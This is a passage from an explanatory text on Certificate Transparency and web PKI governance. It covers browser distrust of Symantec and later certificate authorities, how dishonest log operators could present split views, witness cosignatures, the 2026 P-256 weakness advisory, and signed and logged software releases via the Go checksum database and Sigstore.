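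Logs could publish a hash of each name instead of the name itself. This would hide little, since an attacker could hash likely guesses such as vpn.bank.example and look for matches. It would also weaken the bank's own defence, because the bank could search only for names it thought of and would miss a false certificate for any other name under its domain.

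## How browsers withdraw trust: Symantec and later cases

When someone finds a bad certificate in the logs, the CA can revoke it. If the CA has become unreliable, browser vendors have to remove its roots from their root stores or limit which of its certificates they accept. Their hardest case was Symantec, a US security company that had bought several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte.

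### The test certificates of 2015

In 2015 Google found that Symantec had signed a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, for names belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec checked again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for names that nobody had ever registered.

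As early as 2009, Symantec's staff were making test certificates under roots that browsers trusted, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, Mozilla's public list of complaints against the company and its replies. Some testers could order certificates through old tools without anyone reviewing the request. Most of the certificates were for unregistered domain names, which the industry's rules had allowed until April 2014.

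Google objected that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after an audit. It demanded a detailed explanation and an independent security audit. It also required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required this of all CAs. Until then, Chrome had expected logging only for extended validation certificates.

### From 127 certificates to 30,000

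On 19 January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. He had found them by searching the logs for the words "test" and "example". According to the company's account in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean partner, and the next day revoked the 31 that were still valid.

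CrossCert was one of four partners that could check applicants and issue certificates from Symantec's intermediates on their own. Symantec's software held requests with risky content, such as the word "test", until someone reviewed them. CrossCert's managers allowed staff to override these holds for test certificates, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

Symantec relied on outside auditors to supervise its partners. CrossCert's latest audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, but CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016. To save money, it had also left some of its intermediates out of the audit, and the auditor's report did not mention the omission. The other partners' audits should have worried Symantec too. At Certsuperior, an auditor found poorly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Certisur had no audit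 against the industry's rules for website certificates. Only Certisign's audits appeared to be in order, though the latest was overdue.

In March, Google wrote that the number of certificates involved had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. That matches the total Symantec had promised to recheck or review, which was more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the other three partners.

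The investigation showed that Symantec had supervised its partners badly and that CrossCert had issued certificates for names that neither company controlled. CrossCert had also kept incomplete records of its telephone checks on some other applicants. The investigation did not show that all 30,000 certificates named the wrong owner. Mozilla thought it was luck that the other partners had not had the same trouble as CrossCert.

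Symantec rejected Google's figure of 30,000. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, and said that only 127 certificates were mis-issued, with no harm to consumers. Symantec counted certificates it knew to be wrong, while Google counted those whose checks it could no longer rely on. Google's number matters more to a browser, which cannot tell a properly checked certificate from a badly checked one. But Google described all 30,000 as mis-issued, which could lead readers to think that someone had found 30,000 false certificates.

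Symantec also complained, eWeek reported, that Google had singled it out when every major CA had made mistakes. Symantec had a point about the test certificates. Jeremy's *Test Certificates* (2017), a message to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, counted 663 certificates labelled as tests, from several CAs. The label alone does not make a certificate improper. But Google complained mainly about the partners and about how slowly Symantec disclosed what it knew.

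Symantec ended the partner programme for website certificates, which Mozilla described in its list as a swift and comprehensive reaction. But Symantec refused to revoke all the partners' certificates at once. Medin argued that mass revocation would disrupt customers and that CAs should reserve it for clear security risks. The industry's rules require a CA to revoke any certificate it learns was issued in breach of them, and Google's Ryan Sleevi asked in reply whether Symantec believed it could ignore rules it disagreed with.

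### Why an overnight removal was impractical

Browser vendors had disabled DigiNotar within days, but Symantec was far larger. Google said in its March post that Symantec accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, though the share had fallen since. In Firefox's usage data, Symantec accounted for 42% of the browser's certificate checks. Google warned that the 42% figure overstated the likely damage, partly because it gave extra weight to busy sites.

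If Chrome had rejected all these certificates at once, its users would have seen warnings across much of the web. Google feared that this would teach people to ignore warnings, and that site owners would have to choose a new CA in a hurry. Some sites also served old devices that recognised only a few long-established roots, including Symantec's.

Symantec described further risks in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (2017), a discussion started by Gervase Markham, who handled the case for Mozilla. Some customers had built devices and phone apps that accepted only certificates from a particular Symantec root. Replacing the server's certificate would cut these off until their makers changed the software. Some large organisations estimated that planning a move to another CA could take years, because they had no full record of where they used certificates. Symantec had an obvious interest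 in stressing such problems, but earlier use of pinning had already shown that users can be locked out when software is tied to one key.

Google had recently imposed similar penalties on two smaller CAs, StartCom and the Chinese company WoSign. In the same discussion, Richard Wang of WoSign called the loss of trust disastrous and said that his company had been replacing customers' certificates since October 2016. Sleevi answered that WoSign had knowingly deceived people. A StartCom customer, replying to Google's proposal, complained that honest website owners were suffering for dishonesty about the two companies' business relationship. Another participant replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, browsers must reject everything it has issued.

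### The sanction, step by step

Google's first proposal, on 23 March 2017, had three parts. Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less. It would stop displaying company names from Symantec's extended validation certificates for at least a year. It would also lower a limit on existing certificates over successive releases, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64, so that site owners would replace the longest-lived or oldest ones first.

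Website developers found the third part confusing. Google's post applied the limit to a certificate's whole lifetime, but Ayer pointed out that an accompanying document applied it to the certificate's age. One developer noted that although the plan was gradual for the web as a whole, any single site would still break suddenly when a particular browser release came out. He suggested warnings that grew stronger over time. Google had considered this and rejected it because it would let browsers keep sending private data over connections they no longer trusted.

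Symantec made a counter-proposal on 26 April. It offered outside audits of its extended validation certificates and its partners' certificates, quarterly company-wide audits, and the option of certificates valid for three months. For certificates valid longer than nine months, it would check again at nine months that the holder controlled the domain name. Existing certificates would stay valid. One participant was disappointed that Symantec was offering only more audits and a promise to do better, when its audits had already failed to prevent the problem.

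Under the final plan of 27 July, Symantec would hand over issuance to an independently run system, and browsers would stop trusting its old one in two main steps. Symantec chose the CA DigiCert to run the new system, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding it, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

1. In October 2017, Chrome 62 began to show a notice in its developer tools on sites whose certificates would fail first.
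2. On 1 December 2017, DigiCert took over issuance. From version 65, Chrome rejected any certificate that Symantec's old system had issued after that date.
3. In April 2018, Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
4. In October 2018, Chrome 70 began to reject everything else from the old system. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that Google applied this to a small percentage of users first and to everyone over several weeks.

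The date in the third step came from the 2015 sanction, under which Symantec had logged all its certificates since 1 June 2016. Outsiders could inspect those certificates, but many earlier ones were in no public log. Chrome could therefore stop trusting the earlier, riskier group six months before the rest.

Google chose the release dates to suit website owners. It ruled out Chrome 62 because that would have left them too little time, and Chrome 63 because many companies make no changes to their systems in December. Test versions of Chrome rejected the certificates weeks before the main release, and many sites replaced theirs then. Others would have replaced a certificate anyway when it expired.

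The drawback of the delay was that users kept accepting certificates from the old system for up to 15 months after Google had decided to remove it. Google reserved the right to move faster if new risks emerged.

### Cut-off dates for new certificates

Chrome now has a less disruptive way to distrust a CA, which the logs make possible. Its developers choose a cut-off date, and the browser rejects any of the CA's certificates whose earliest SCT is later than that date. Older certificates keep working until they expire. Symantec's customers had to replace certificates that were still valid, but a site can now usually wait until its next renewal to switch CAs.

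Chrome uses the SCT date because the CA writes a certificate's start date and can backdate it, as Symantec had once done for a customer. The date in an SCT comes from the log, so the method depends on honest log operators. Since Chrome uses the earliest SCT, a single dishonest operator could sign a false date that lets a certificate issued after the cut-off pass the check.

Google used this method against Entrust, one of the oldest CAs. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, but no break-in or stolen key. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024), published hours before Google's announcement, described the company's problems with Mozilla and other root stores. Apple and Mozilla also stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. A notice by DigiCert, a competitor, gives cut-off dates of 11 November 2024 for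 Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

The next removals, of the Taiwanese CA Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock, followed the same pattern. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as the Entrust announcement. The news site The Stack reports that Chunghwa Telecom had mis-issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and resisted calls to revoke them.

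Google used several methods to withdraw trust from eMudhra, the CA whose private keys anyone could guess. It blocked the weak intermediates at once and later removed the root above them, which eMudhra had used for one type of key. It set a cut-off date for eMudhra's other root. Mozilla chose the same date, and Microsoft scheduled its removal for the same day, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1 root* (2026).

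| CA | Trigger | Evidence | Notice period | Outcome in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Test certificates and badly supervised partners | Log searches, audit reports, Symantec's own answers | 9 months to the first main removal, 15 to the last | Rejected all certificates from the old system |
| Entrust, 2024 | Six years of compliance failures | Public incident reports | 4½ months | Rejected new certificates only |
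| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | Public incident reports | 2 months | Rejected new certificates only |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Private keys that anyone could guess | Messages signed with the keys | None for the intermediates, under 4 weeks for the remaining root | Blocked the intermediates, removed one root, rejected new certificates under the other |

The notice period depended partly on the danger and on how many certificates needed replacing. Anyone could have forged certificates with eMudhra's keys, so a warning period would mainly have helped attackers. Entrust's failures were long-standing, and a few more months added little risk. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), which is very few for a browser vendor. Shorter notice is also easier to justify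 when existing certificates keep working.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will make cut-off dates more effective. A CA's last accepted certificate expires within seven months of the cut-off under the current 200-day limit, and will expire in less than seven weeks under the 47-day limit planned for 2029. Google gave a similar reason for proposing nine-month certificates in 2017, saying that all of Symantec's customers could move within that time if Symantec failed again.

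### Rule-maker, investigator and judge

In these cases, a few companies hold a great deal of power. Google requires a CA's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of keeping it in the root store, and Google decides whether it does. Sleevi announced the 2015 sanctions, posted the March 2017 proposal and questioned Symantec on Mozilla's mailing list. Google put the March proposal through its public procedure for changes to Chrome, partly for transparency, but in July it skipped the procedure's formal approval and called the matter "a product-level decision". None of Google's announcements names an outside body to which a CA could appeal.

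Google also has interests of its own. It operates certificate logs, and its CA, Google Trust Services, competes with the companies it judges. In 2017 it depended on Symantec, whose root had signed Google's own intermediate. The final plan exempted intermediates that other organisations ran and audited independently. Mozilla's list names Google and Apple as the only outside companies still running such intermediates in Symantec's programme. The exemption had a sound reason, since Symantec's staff and partners had not checked those certificates, but Google benefited from a rule it was writing.

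Other facts count against the suspicion that Google uses its root store to win customers. In its notices, Google tells affected websites to move to any other CA that Chrome trusts, without recommending its own. Chrome's coming ban on P-256 CA keys also affects Google's own CA. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that Google Trust Services now discourages customers from using one of its own roots. The ban also shows how far Google's power extends beyond punishing misconduct, since it applies to the whole industry and came with about three and a half months' notice.

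The public incident process offers some protection. CAs report their failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question them. Mozilla's entry *eMudhra* is a current example. In the Symantec case, Mozilla published the company's reply under each complaint and had Symantec confirm the facts. It also struck out complaints for lack of evidence, including a claim that customers could take control of one another's certificates.

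Markham struck out another complaint, about poorly audited intermediates, on 21 April 2017. He restored it four days later because Sleevi had objected, citing audit documents and Mozilla's own policy. Anyone can check Sleevi's argument against the documents, but he worked for the company that was preparing its own penalty against Symantec.

Some groups are also more likely than others to join an open discussion. Symantec said that large organisations rarely let their employees comment publicly on security matters. Researchers, browser staff and rival CAs took part freely. Google did respond to objections about disruption by moving the first removal of old certificates from August 2017 to April 2018.

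Other root stores only partly limit Google's power over CAs. Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla each keep their own list, and Apple's rules prevent Chrome from using Google's on iPhones. Companies can also reinstall a rejected root on their own computers. But a bank wants its website to work in every major browser, so a CA that any one of them rejects is nearly useless to it. If Chrome wrongly rejects a CA, the other vendors cannot reverse that decision and can only reject further CAs themselves.

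Browser vendors hesitate to act alone. Google observed in 2017 that when only one browser rejects a site, people often blame the browser. This restrains a small vendor more than a large one. Markham's *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017) shows that he had proposed rejecting the oldest Symantec certificates from 1 December 2017, while Google chose the following April. Going first would have exposed Firefox to the risk of broken sites, so Markham would have needed wider approval within Mozilla. He announced that Mozilla would use Google's date unless it decided otherwise within days, and the dates in Mozilla's published plan were within a few weeks of Google's.

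When several vendors reject the same CA, their agreement supports the decision less than it seems to, because some may be following Chrome. Outsiders can use the public record to check the facts behind a removal, and in Symantec's case the facts justified a severe penalty. But the record gives them much less influence over how severe the penalty is or when it takes effect.

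## What keeps the log operators honest

With Certificate Transparency, browsers and website owners rely on the companies that run the logs to be honest. A log operator might cheat because a government orders it to, or an intruder might take over its servers and cheat in its name. Either can promise to log a certificate and never do so, or show different people different versions of the log.

### A broken promise and a split view

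If the operator signs an SCT for a false bank.example certificate but never adds the certificate to the log, the bank's monitor won't find it. The only evidence is the SCT, which the interceptor shows just to his victims.

Newer logs make it easier to prove that an operator broke its promise to log a certificate. McPherrin of Let's Encrypt notes in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025) that SCTs from tile-based logs include the entry's position, so the operator must choose the position before signing. Anyone who has such an SCT can look up that position and see whether the certificate is there.

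In a split view, the operator adds the false certificate only to a version of the log that the bank never sees. If the log has six entries, the operator makes two versions with different seventh entries, a harmless certificate E6 in one and the false bank certificate X in the other, and signs a tree head for each version.

```
                        E6  →  size 7, top hash T    (shown to the bank's monitor)
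                      /
E0 E1 E2 E3 E4 E5  ──
                      \
                        X   →  size 7, top hash T′   (shown to the customer's side)
```

Someone checking on the customer's behalf asks for proof that X is in the log. The operator sends the hashes *i* and *k* from the earlier example, and the calculation correctly gives T′. The monitor gets the same two hashes for E6 and correctly calculates T. Both versions extend the six-entry log, so consistency proofs from any earlier tree head also succeed.

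The operator then has to keep the two audiences apart permanently, because no later version of the log can extend both T and T′. If the audiences ever compare tree heads, they will have two contradictory statements, both signed by the operator.

### Auditing a sample of SCTs

All the major browsers require SCTs from at least two operators. This makes a broken promise harder to arrange, but no easier to detect. To detect one, somebody has to take the SCTs that browsers have received and check that the certificates are in the logs.

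*Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome has audited logs since March 2021. For users who have agreed to share extra security data, Chrome sends Google the certificates and SCTs from a small random sample of connections, and Google looks for the certificates in its own copies of the logs. If a certificate is missing after the deadline for adding it, the operator has either failed to add it or shown Google a different version of the log. The audits gave Google a way to check other companies' logs, and a year later it stopped requiring an SCT from a Google log.

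Sampling works much better against mass surveillance than against an attack on one person. If a browser checks a fraction *q* of connections and an attacker uses a false certificate for *N* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Suppose *q*, the chance that a connection is sampled, is one in 10,000. If each of the 298,140 addresses in DigiNotar's records had made one connection, the sample would have included about 30 of them, and the chance of missing them all would have been negligible. An attacker who intercepts 100 connections by a single dissident has a 99% chance of avoiding the sample. An attacker who controls all of the victim's internet access can also block the report of a sampled connection.

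A larger sample would reduce users' privacy, because a certificate reveals which site a person visited. A browser can reveal less by sending only the first few bits of an entry's hash. The auditor returns every logged hash that begins with those bits, and the browser looks for the full match.

### Why users do not exchange tree heads

Engineers' early answer to split views was "gossip", in which browsers, websites and monitors share the data they receive from logs. After the customer leaves the café, her browser could give the bank's real server the SCTs it received there, and the bank would find one for a certificate it never ordered. Browsers could also send tree heads to the websites they visit, which would pass them on to other visitors until one browser or website had both T and T′.

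No major browser adopted gossip, and an IETF proposal for it lapsed in 2018. Privacy was a large obstacle. An SCT identifies a site, and even a tree head can identify a person if the operator gives that person a unique one. Browsers also normally receive SCTs rather than tree heads, so they would first have to ask the log for a proof, revealing to the operator which certificate they are interested in.

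Gossip also needs many participants before it protects anyone. Browser vendors would have to build it, and websites would have to store and forward data that mostly benefits other people. An attacker who controls a victim's network can also block the exchange, and the browser has no way to distinguish this from an ordinary connection failure.

### Witnesses

With witnesses, the comparison happens before users rely on a tree head. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest tree head it has signed for each log. The operator sends it every new tree head with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the tree head and stores it. The specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines this signature as the witness's statement that, at the stated time, the tree head is the largest consistent version of the log it has seen.

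An honest witness that has signed one version of the log, T, will refuse a different version of the same size, T′, because no consistency proof can connect the two. But it has no record of what the operator has sent to other witnesses. Users therefore need to require enough signatures that the operator can't get each version signed by a separate group of honest witnesses.

Let there be *n* witnesses, and suppose users accept a tree head only with signatures from *t* of them. For a split view, the operator needs a group *A* of *t* witnesses to sign T and a group *B* of *t* witnesses to sign T′. The number of witnesses in both groups is

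|*A* ∩ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∪ *B*| ≥ 2*t* − *n*,

because |*A*| and |*B*| are both *t*, and the two groups together can't contain more than *n* different witnesses. Everyone in the overlap has signed two conflicting tree heads, which honest witnesses never do. A split view therefore needs at least 2*t* − *n* dishonest witnesses. The log can keep working as long as *t* witnesses respond, so it can tolerate *n* − *t* absences.

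For 15 witnesses, the choices look like this:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absences the log can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

Suppose a log has fifteen witnesses. If seven must sign, the operator could show one version of the log, T, to seven honest witnesses and a conflicting version, T′, to another seven. If ten must sign, the operator needs five dishonest witnesses to sign both versions, and the log still works with five witnesses offline. Each additional signature required raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed by two and lowers the number that can be offline by one.

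The figure of five means little unless the witnesses are independent. If each of the 15 independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least five are corrupt is about three in ten million. If one company runs five of them, that probability is at least 1%, because corrupting the company is enough. A shared cloud provider, a shared software flaw or a court with power over several witnesses could also make them fail together. An honest witness can also break the rule by accident, for instance if it restores an old backup and loses its record of a tree head it has signed.

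Browsers don't require witness signatures for ordinary certificates, because witnesses sign tree heads and an SCT isn't tied to one. Merkle Tree Certificates will change this, since Chrome plans to require a signature from a mirror. The formula gives no protection when one signature is enough and there are several mirrors to choose from. The protection comes from the copy that each mirror publishes, because an honest mirror that signs the version with X also makes X public. The bank's monitor would therefore have to read every mirror that Chrome accepts.

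### Three faults

In May 2020 attackers broke into the servers of CT2, a log run by DigiCert, through a newly published flaw in Salt, a program for managing many servers. DigiCert concluded that the log's signing key was compromised but did not believe the attackers had used it. It closed the log to new entries, and Chrome retired it. Existing certificates kept working because Chrome continued to accept SCTs dated before the break-in. This cut-off gave limited protection, because anyone with the key could have backdated an SCT. The attackers would still have needed an SCT from another operator for Chrome to accept a certificate.

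A much smaller fault, a single flipped bit, ended DigiCert's Yeti2022 log in the summer of 2021. Andrew Ayer, the researcher who had found Symantec's test certificates, noticed that the log's entries no longer produced the top hash DigiCert had signed. The bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, perhaps because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. If DigiCert corrected the hash, the log would no longer match tree heads it had already published. To keep those tree heads valid, DigiCert would have needed an entry that matched the wrong hash, and SHA-256 makes finding one impractical. DigiCert stopped accepting entries, and CAs moved to other logs. Browsers have to treat such an accident the same way as tampering because an auditor can't tell them apart.

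The half-hour overload of Valsorda's log Tuscolo2026h2 in August 2026 did less harm. The log still accepted some new certificates, but took up to 80 seconds to do so. Valsorda traced the trouble to poor settings and a software bug. The database used to recognise duplicate certificates had grown to 22 gigabytes, but its cache had only 2 megabytes of memory. As the database slowed down, the process that adds entries to the tree waited behind incoming requests, sometimes for tens of seconds. One to three of the gaps between tree heads exceeded 60 seconds.

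An alarm went off within a minute or so, but Valsorda's phone had run out of battery overnight, and a colleague dealt with the problem alone. The log recovered as soon as the colleague blocked the addresses that were sending the copied certificates. Valsorda then enlarged the cache, gave the tree-building process priority and capped submissions at 750 a second. The next day the sender used other addresses to send about 225 certificates a second, and the log ran faster than it had before the incident.

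### The warning about P-256

Browsers could replace each of these logs with another. A weakness in the signature algorithm that most logs share would be harder to escape.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the agency's press release, which said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected.

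Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. He bases this on a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. The list includes Ed25519, every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, and a specialised family of algorithms that mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. It omits RSA, an older algorithm that relies on a different mathematical problem. Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing.

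Hurst, the founder of Google's CA, drew a weaker conclusion the same day. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Similarly, the security developer Matthew Garrett explains in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out Ed25519 does not imply that it is insecure.

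Chrome announced on 3 December that it plans to reject P-256 CA keys from March 2027. Hurst wrote the next day that the announcement supports Valsorda's reading. The rule will be costly for Google's own CA, so Google presumably had a strong reason for it. In another article, *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), Hurst infers that the attack is expensive, because Chrome is targeting CA keys, each of which can sign for any website, and leaving websites' own P-256 keys alone for now. He would have expected a broader ban if the attack were cheap.

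The evidence now supports Valsorda's view on P-256, but it is weaker for Ed25519, which Chrome's rule does not cover. The danger could also be wider than he thinks. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said he had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Nobody has published the attack or the resources it requires.

### Which keys the logs use, and what could replace them

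The 2013 specification for certificate logs allows P-256 and RSA signatures, and most logs use P-256. Google set a date only for CA keys and did not mention the logs. An operator can't give an existing log a new key, because browsers identify a log by the hash of its public key. The operator would have to open a new log and wait for browsers to accept it. Operators already do this regularly to cover new ranges of certificate expiry dates. RSA could be a stopgap, though its signatures are larger.

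Merkle Tree Certificates are the long-term replacement. Chrome has no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets early February 2027 as the target for making Merkle Tree Certificates generally available, though the date also depends on browsers. SecurityBrief reports that Google plans to invite established log operators to help launch the system.

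Witnesses are better prepared, at least in principle. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows them to sign with either Ed25519 or the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-44, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new deployments. Witnesses that still use Ed25519 would be vulnerable if Valsorda is right about that curve.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, also keeps a public log, called Rekor. Its developers built most of the system to use only P-256 and SHA-256, because programs that let a signed file specify its own algorithm have had serious security holes. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work to allow other algorithms from an approved list. Organisations that run their own copy of Sigstore can now choose which of these to accept. For its public service, Sigstore (2025) planned to wait for well-tested post-quantum code in Go, the programming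 language it uses.

Hayden-IO proposes a quicker partial fix in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*. The newest version of Rekor would sign each tree head twice, once with Ed25519 and once with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-65. A single post-quantum signature on the tree head covers all the entries, while adding one of about 3 kilobytes to every entry would greatly increase storage. The proposal was still on the project's to-do list in February 2026. Blauzvern presented a broader redesign in a 2026 talk, *Simplicity through Transparency*, that reduces the data needed to check a signature to little more than a signed tree head.

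These plans depend heavily on ML-DSA. Otto reports that the day before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a result that slightly reduced its own long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but that the method does not break the algorithm in practice. The security consultancy Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), explains that the method's speed-up appears only in problems much larger than those ML-DSA uses, and still recommends switching.

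### What a forger could do

An attacker who could compute P-256 private keys from public keys could make Chrome accept a forged certificate that appears in no log. By Hurst's count, Chrome trusts 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys. The attacker would recover one CA's key and sign a certificate for bank.example, then recover the keys of two logs with different operators and sign two SCTs. If attackers could forge SCTs this way, the logs' clean record in the eMudhra case would be much weaker evidence that nobody had used a forged certificate in Chrome.

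If Hurst is right that the attack is expensive, having to recover three keys is some protection. But the attacker can reuse the keys for other websites, as long as the certificates expire within the range the two logs accept. Once Chrome rejects P-256 CA keys, the attacker will have to trick or break into a CA that uses a stronger key, and the forged SCTs will only hide the resulting certificate.

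A forger can also backdate an SCT, so that a distrusted CA's new certificate passes for one issued before its cut-off date.

Google has published the private keys of two imitation logs, which Chrome's Certificate Transparency pages describe as a last resort for apps whose developers will not update them in time. These apps rely on lists of logs that Google serves to software other than Chrome. CAs will be unable to get SCTs for certificates that expire after June 2027 from the logs on one of these lists, so Google is adding the imitation logs. They record nothing, and Chrome does not accept them. In apps that accept them, the check no longer provides any protection, because anyone can use the published keys to make the required SCTs.

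An attacker with a log's key can also sign tree heads and create a split view without the operator's help. Hayden-IO considers this the most serious case for Sigstore. An attacker who recovers a software developer's key, or even the key of Sigstore's own CA, still has to put the forged signature in the public log, where others can find it. But if the attacker can also forge the signatures of the log and its witnesses, they can show the victim a separate version of the log.

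### What saved tree heads still protect

The NSA's list covers signatures and key exchange, not hash functions. Transparency.dev explains that hash functions don't rely on the mathematics behind today's signatures and are not expected to be broken even by quantum computers.

Anyone who saved a tree head before an attack can still use it to detect later changes to the entries it covers, even if a forger signs the rewritten log. A monitor with a full copy of the log can also keep checking that copy against the top hash in that tree head.

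If someone steals a log's signing key, new tree heads become much less useful as evidence. A monitor can still detect a problem by finding two conflicting tree heads, but the operator can plausibly blame a forger. A user with no saved tree head can't use the signature to tell the real log from a forged one.

An operator could preserve the old record by adding a post-quantum signature to the whole tree before forgery becomes practical. If it waits until after an attack, it could be signing a log that already contains forged entries. Under Hayden-IO's proposal, once an attack is known, users would accept older signatures only on entries that come before a certain position in the log and are covered by a tree head with a valid post-quantum signature. Later entries would need their own post-quantum signatures.

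## Signed and logged software releases

A website's certificate protects a file only while it travels from the site to the user. If an intruder has already replaced the file on the site, the secure connection delivers the wrong file. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that from June to December 2025, attackers compromised hosting infrastructure that served updates for the text editor Notepad++.

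Developers can guard against this by signing or logging the file's hash. The protection then applies to every copy, whichever server it comes from.

### Four claims about a file

Someone who installs a program might want assurance on four separate points.

| Claim | What supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| These are the bytes the publisher released | The publisher's signature | A thief uses the publisher's key or account |
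| Everyone received the same bytes | A public log of file hashes that users' software checks | The log presents a split view, or the software skips the check |
| This process built them | A signed record from the build service, or an independent rebuild | An intruder controls the build, or nobody can repeat it |
| They are harmless | None of these mechanisms | Someone has to examine the code |

A file can have a valid signature and still differ from the one everyone else receives. For example, a thief with the publisher's key can sign a special version for a single victim.

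A file can also pass the first three tests and still be malware. A publisher can sign it, a log can show that everyone received the same file, and a build service can accurately record that it built the file from malicious source code. The log still helps people who examine code confirm that they have the same file as everyone else.

### The Go checksum database

Go, a programming language developed at Google, has the simplest such system. It checks only whether everyone received the same bytes. Go programs use modules, packages of code written by other people, which the go command downloads from sites such as GitHub. The command originally trusted whatever code it received the first time, saved the code's hash in a file called go.sum, and rejected later downloads that didn't match. An attacker who controlled the first download could therefore supply false code, and the command would then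 accept only that code.

Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed the checksum database, a public log of these hashes. Suppose a developer adds version 1.5.2 of the module rsc.io/quote to a project.

1. The go command downloads the code, computes its hash, and finds no entry for this version in the project's go.sum.
2. It asks the database for the hash. If the log has no entry for this version yet, the database downloads the module itself and adds one.
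3. The database returns the entry and a signed tree head. According to The Go Blog, the go command checks an inclusion proof for the entry and a consistency proof for the log before it goes on.
4. If the two hashes match, the go command writes the hash into go.sum. Anyone who later downloads version 1.5.2 for this project must get the same code.

Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code that everyone else downloads. Under this definition, module authors don't have to manage signing keys, and they can't quietly change a version after its release. The site that hosts the code can refuse to supply a module, but it can't substitute another one unnoticed.

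The database can still record the hash of a bad version if the author's first release contains malware, or if an intruder controls the hosting site when the database downloads the code. Everyone then receives the same bad version, so the attacker can no longer send it only to a chosen victim, and researchers have a chance to find it.

To deceive one victim, the attacker would have to compromise the database and keep showing that victim a different log from the one everyone else sees, because the go command saves the latest tree head it has received and stops the build if a later one conflicts with it. Developers can also fetch the tree head through another organisation's server and compare it with their own.

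Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations sign each hash and accepting whatever a majority signed. They rejected this because it would cost more and would not reveal an attack by someone who had compromised a majority of the signers.

The go command stops if the database doesn't respond, whereas most browsers continue after a failed OCSP query. Companies with private code must therefore list their private modules in the tool's settings. Otherwise, the command will send the modules' names to the database and the builds will fail.

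### Signing without a long-lived key

The checksum database doesn't show who released a module. Publishers traditionally showed this by signing with a PGP key. They had to keep the key safe for years, and users had to find and recognise its public half. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, still requires a PGP signature on every file, but PyPI, the main Python registry, has disabled them. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes their replacement, which uses Sigstore.

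Sigstore ties a signature to an account or an automated job instead of a permanent key. Many projects build their releases with a workflow, a script that runs on a service such as GitHub. Such a project would sign a release with Sigstore as follows.

1. The build service gives the running job a signed token that names the project's code repository and the workflow. A developer who signs by hand logs in to an ordinary account and gets a similar token. Both use OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one service with an account at another.
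2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's CA with the token.
3. The CA checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. It binds the new key to the identity in the token.
4. The job signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
5. The job submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which records the time.
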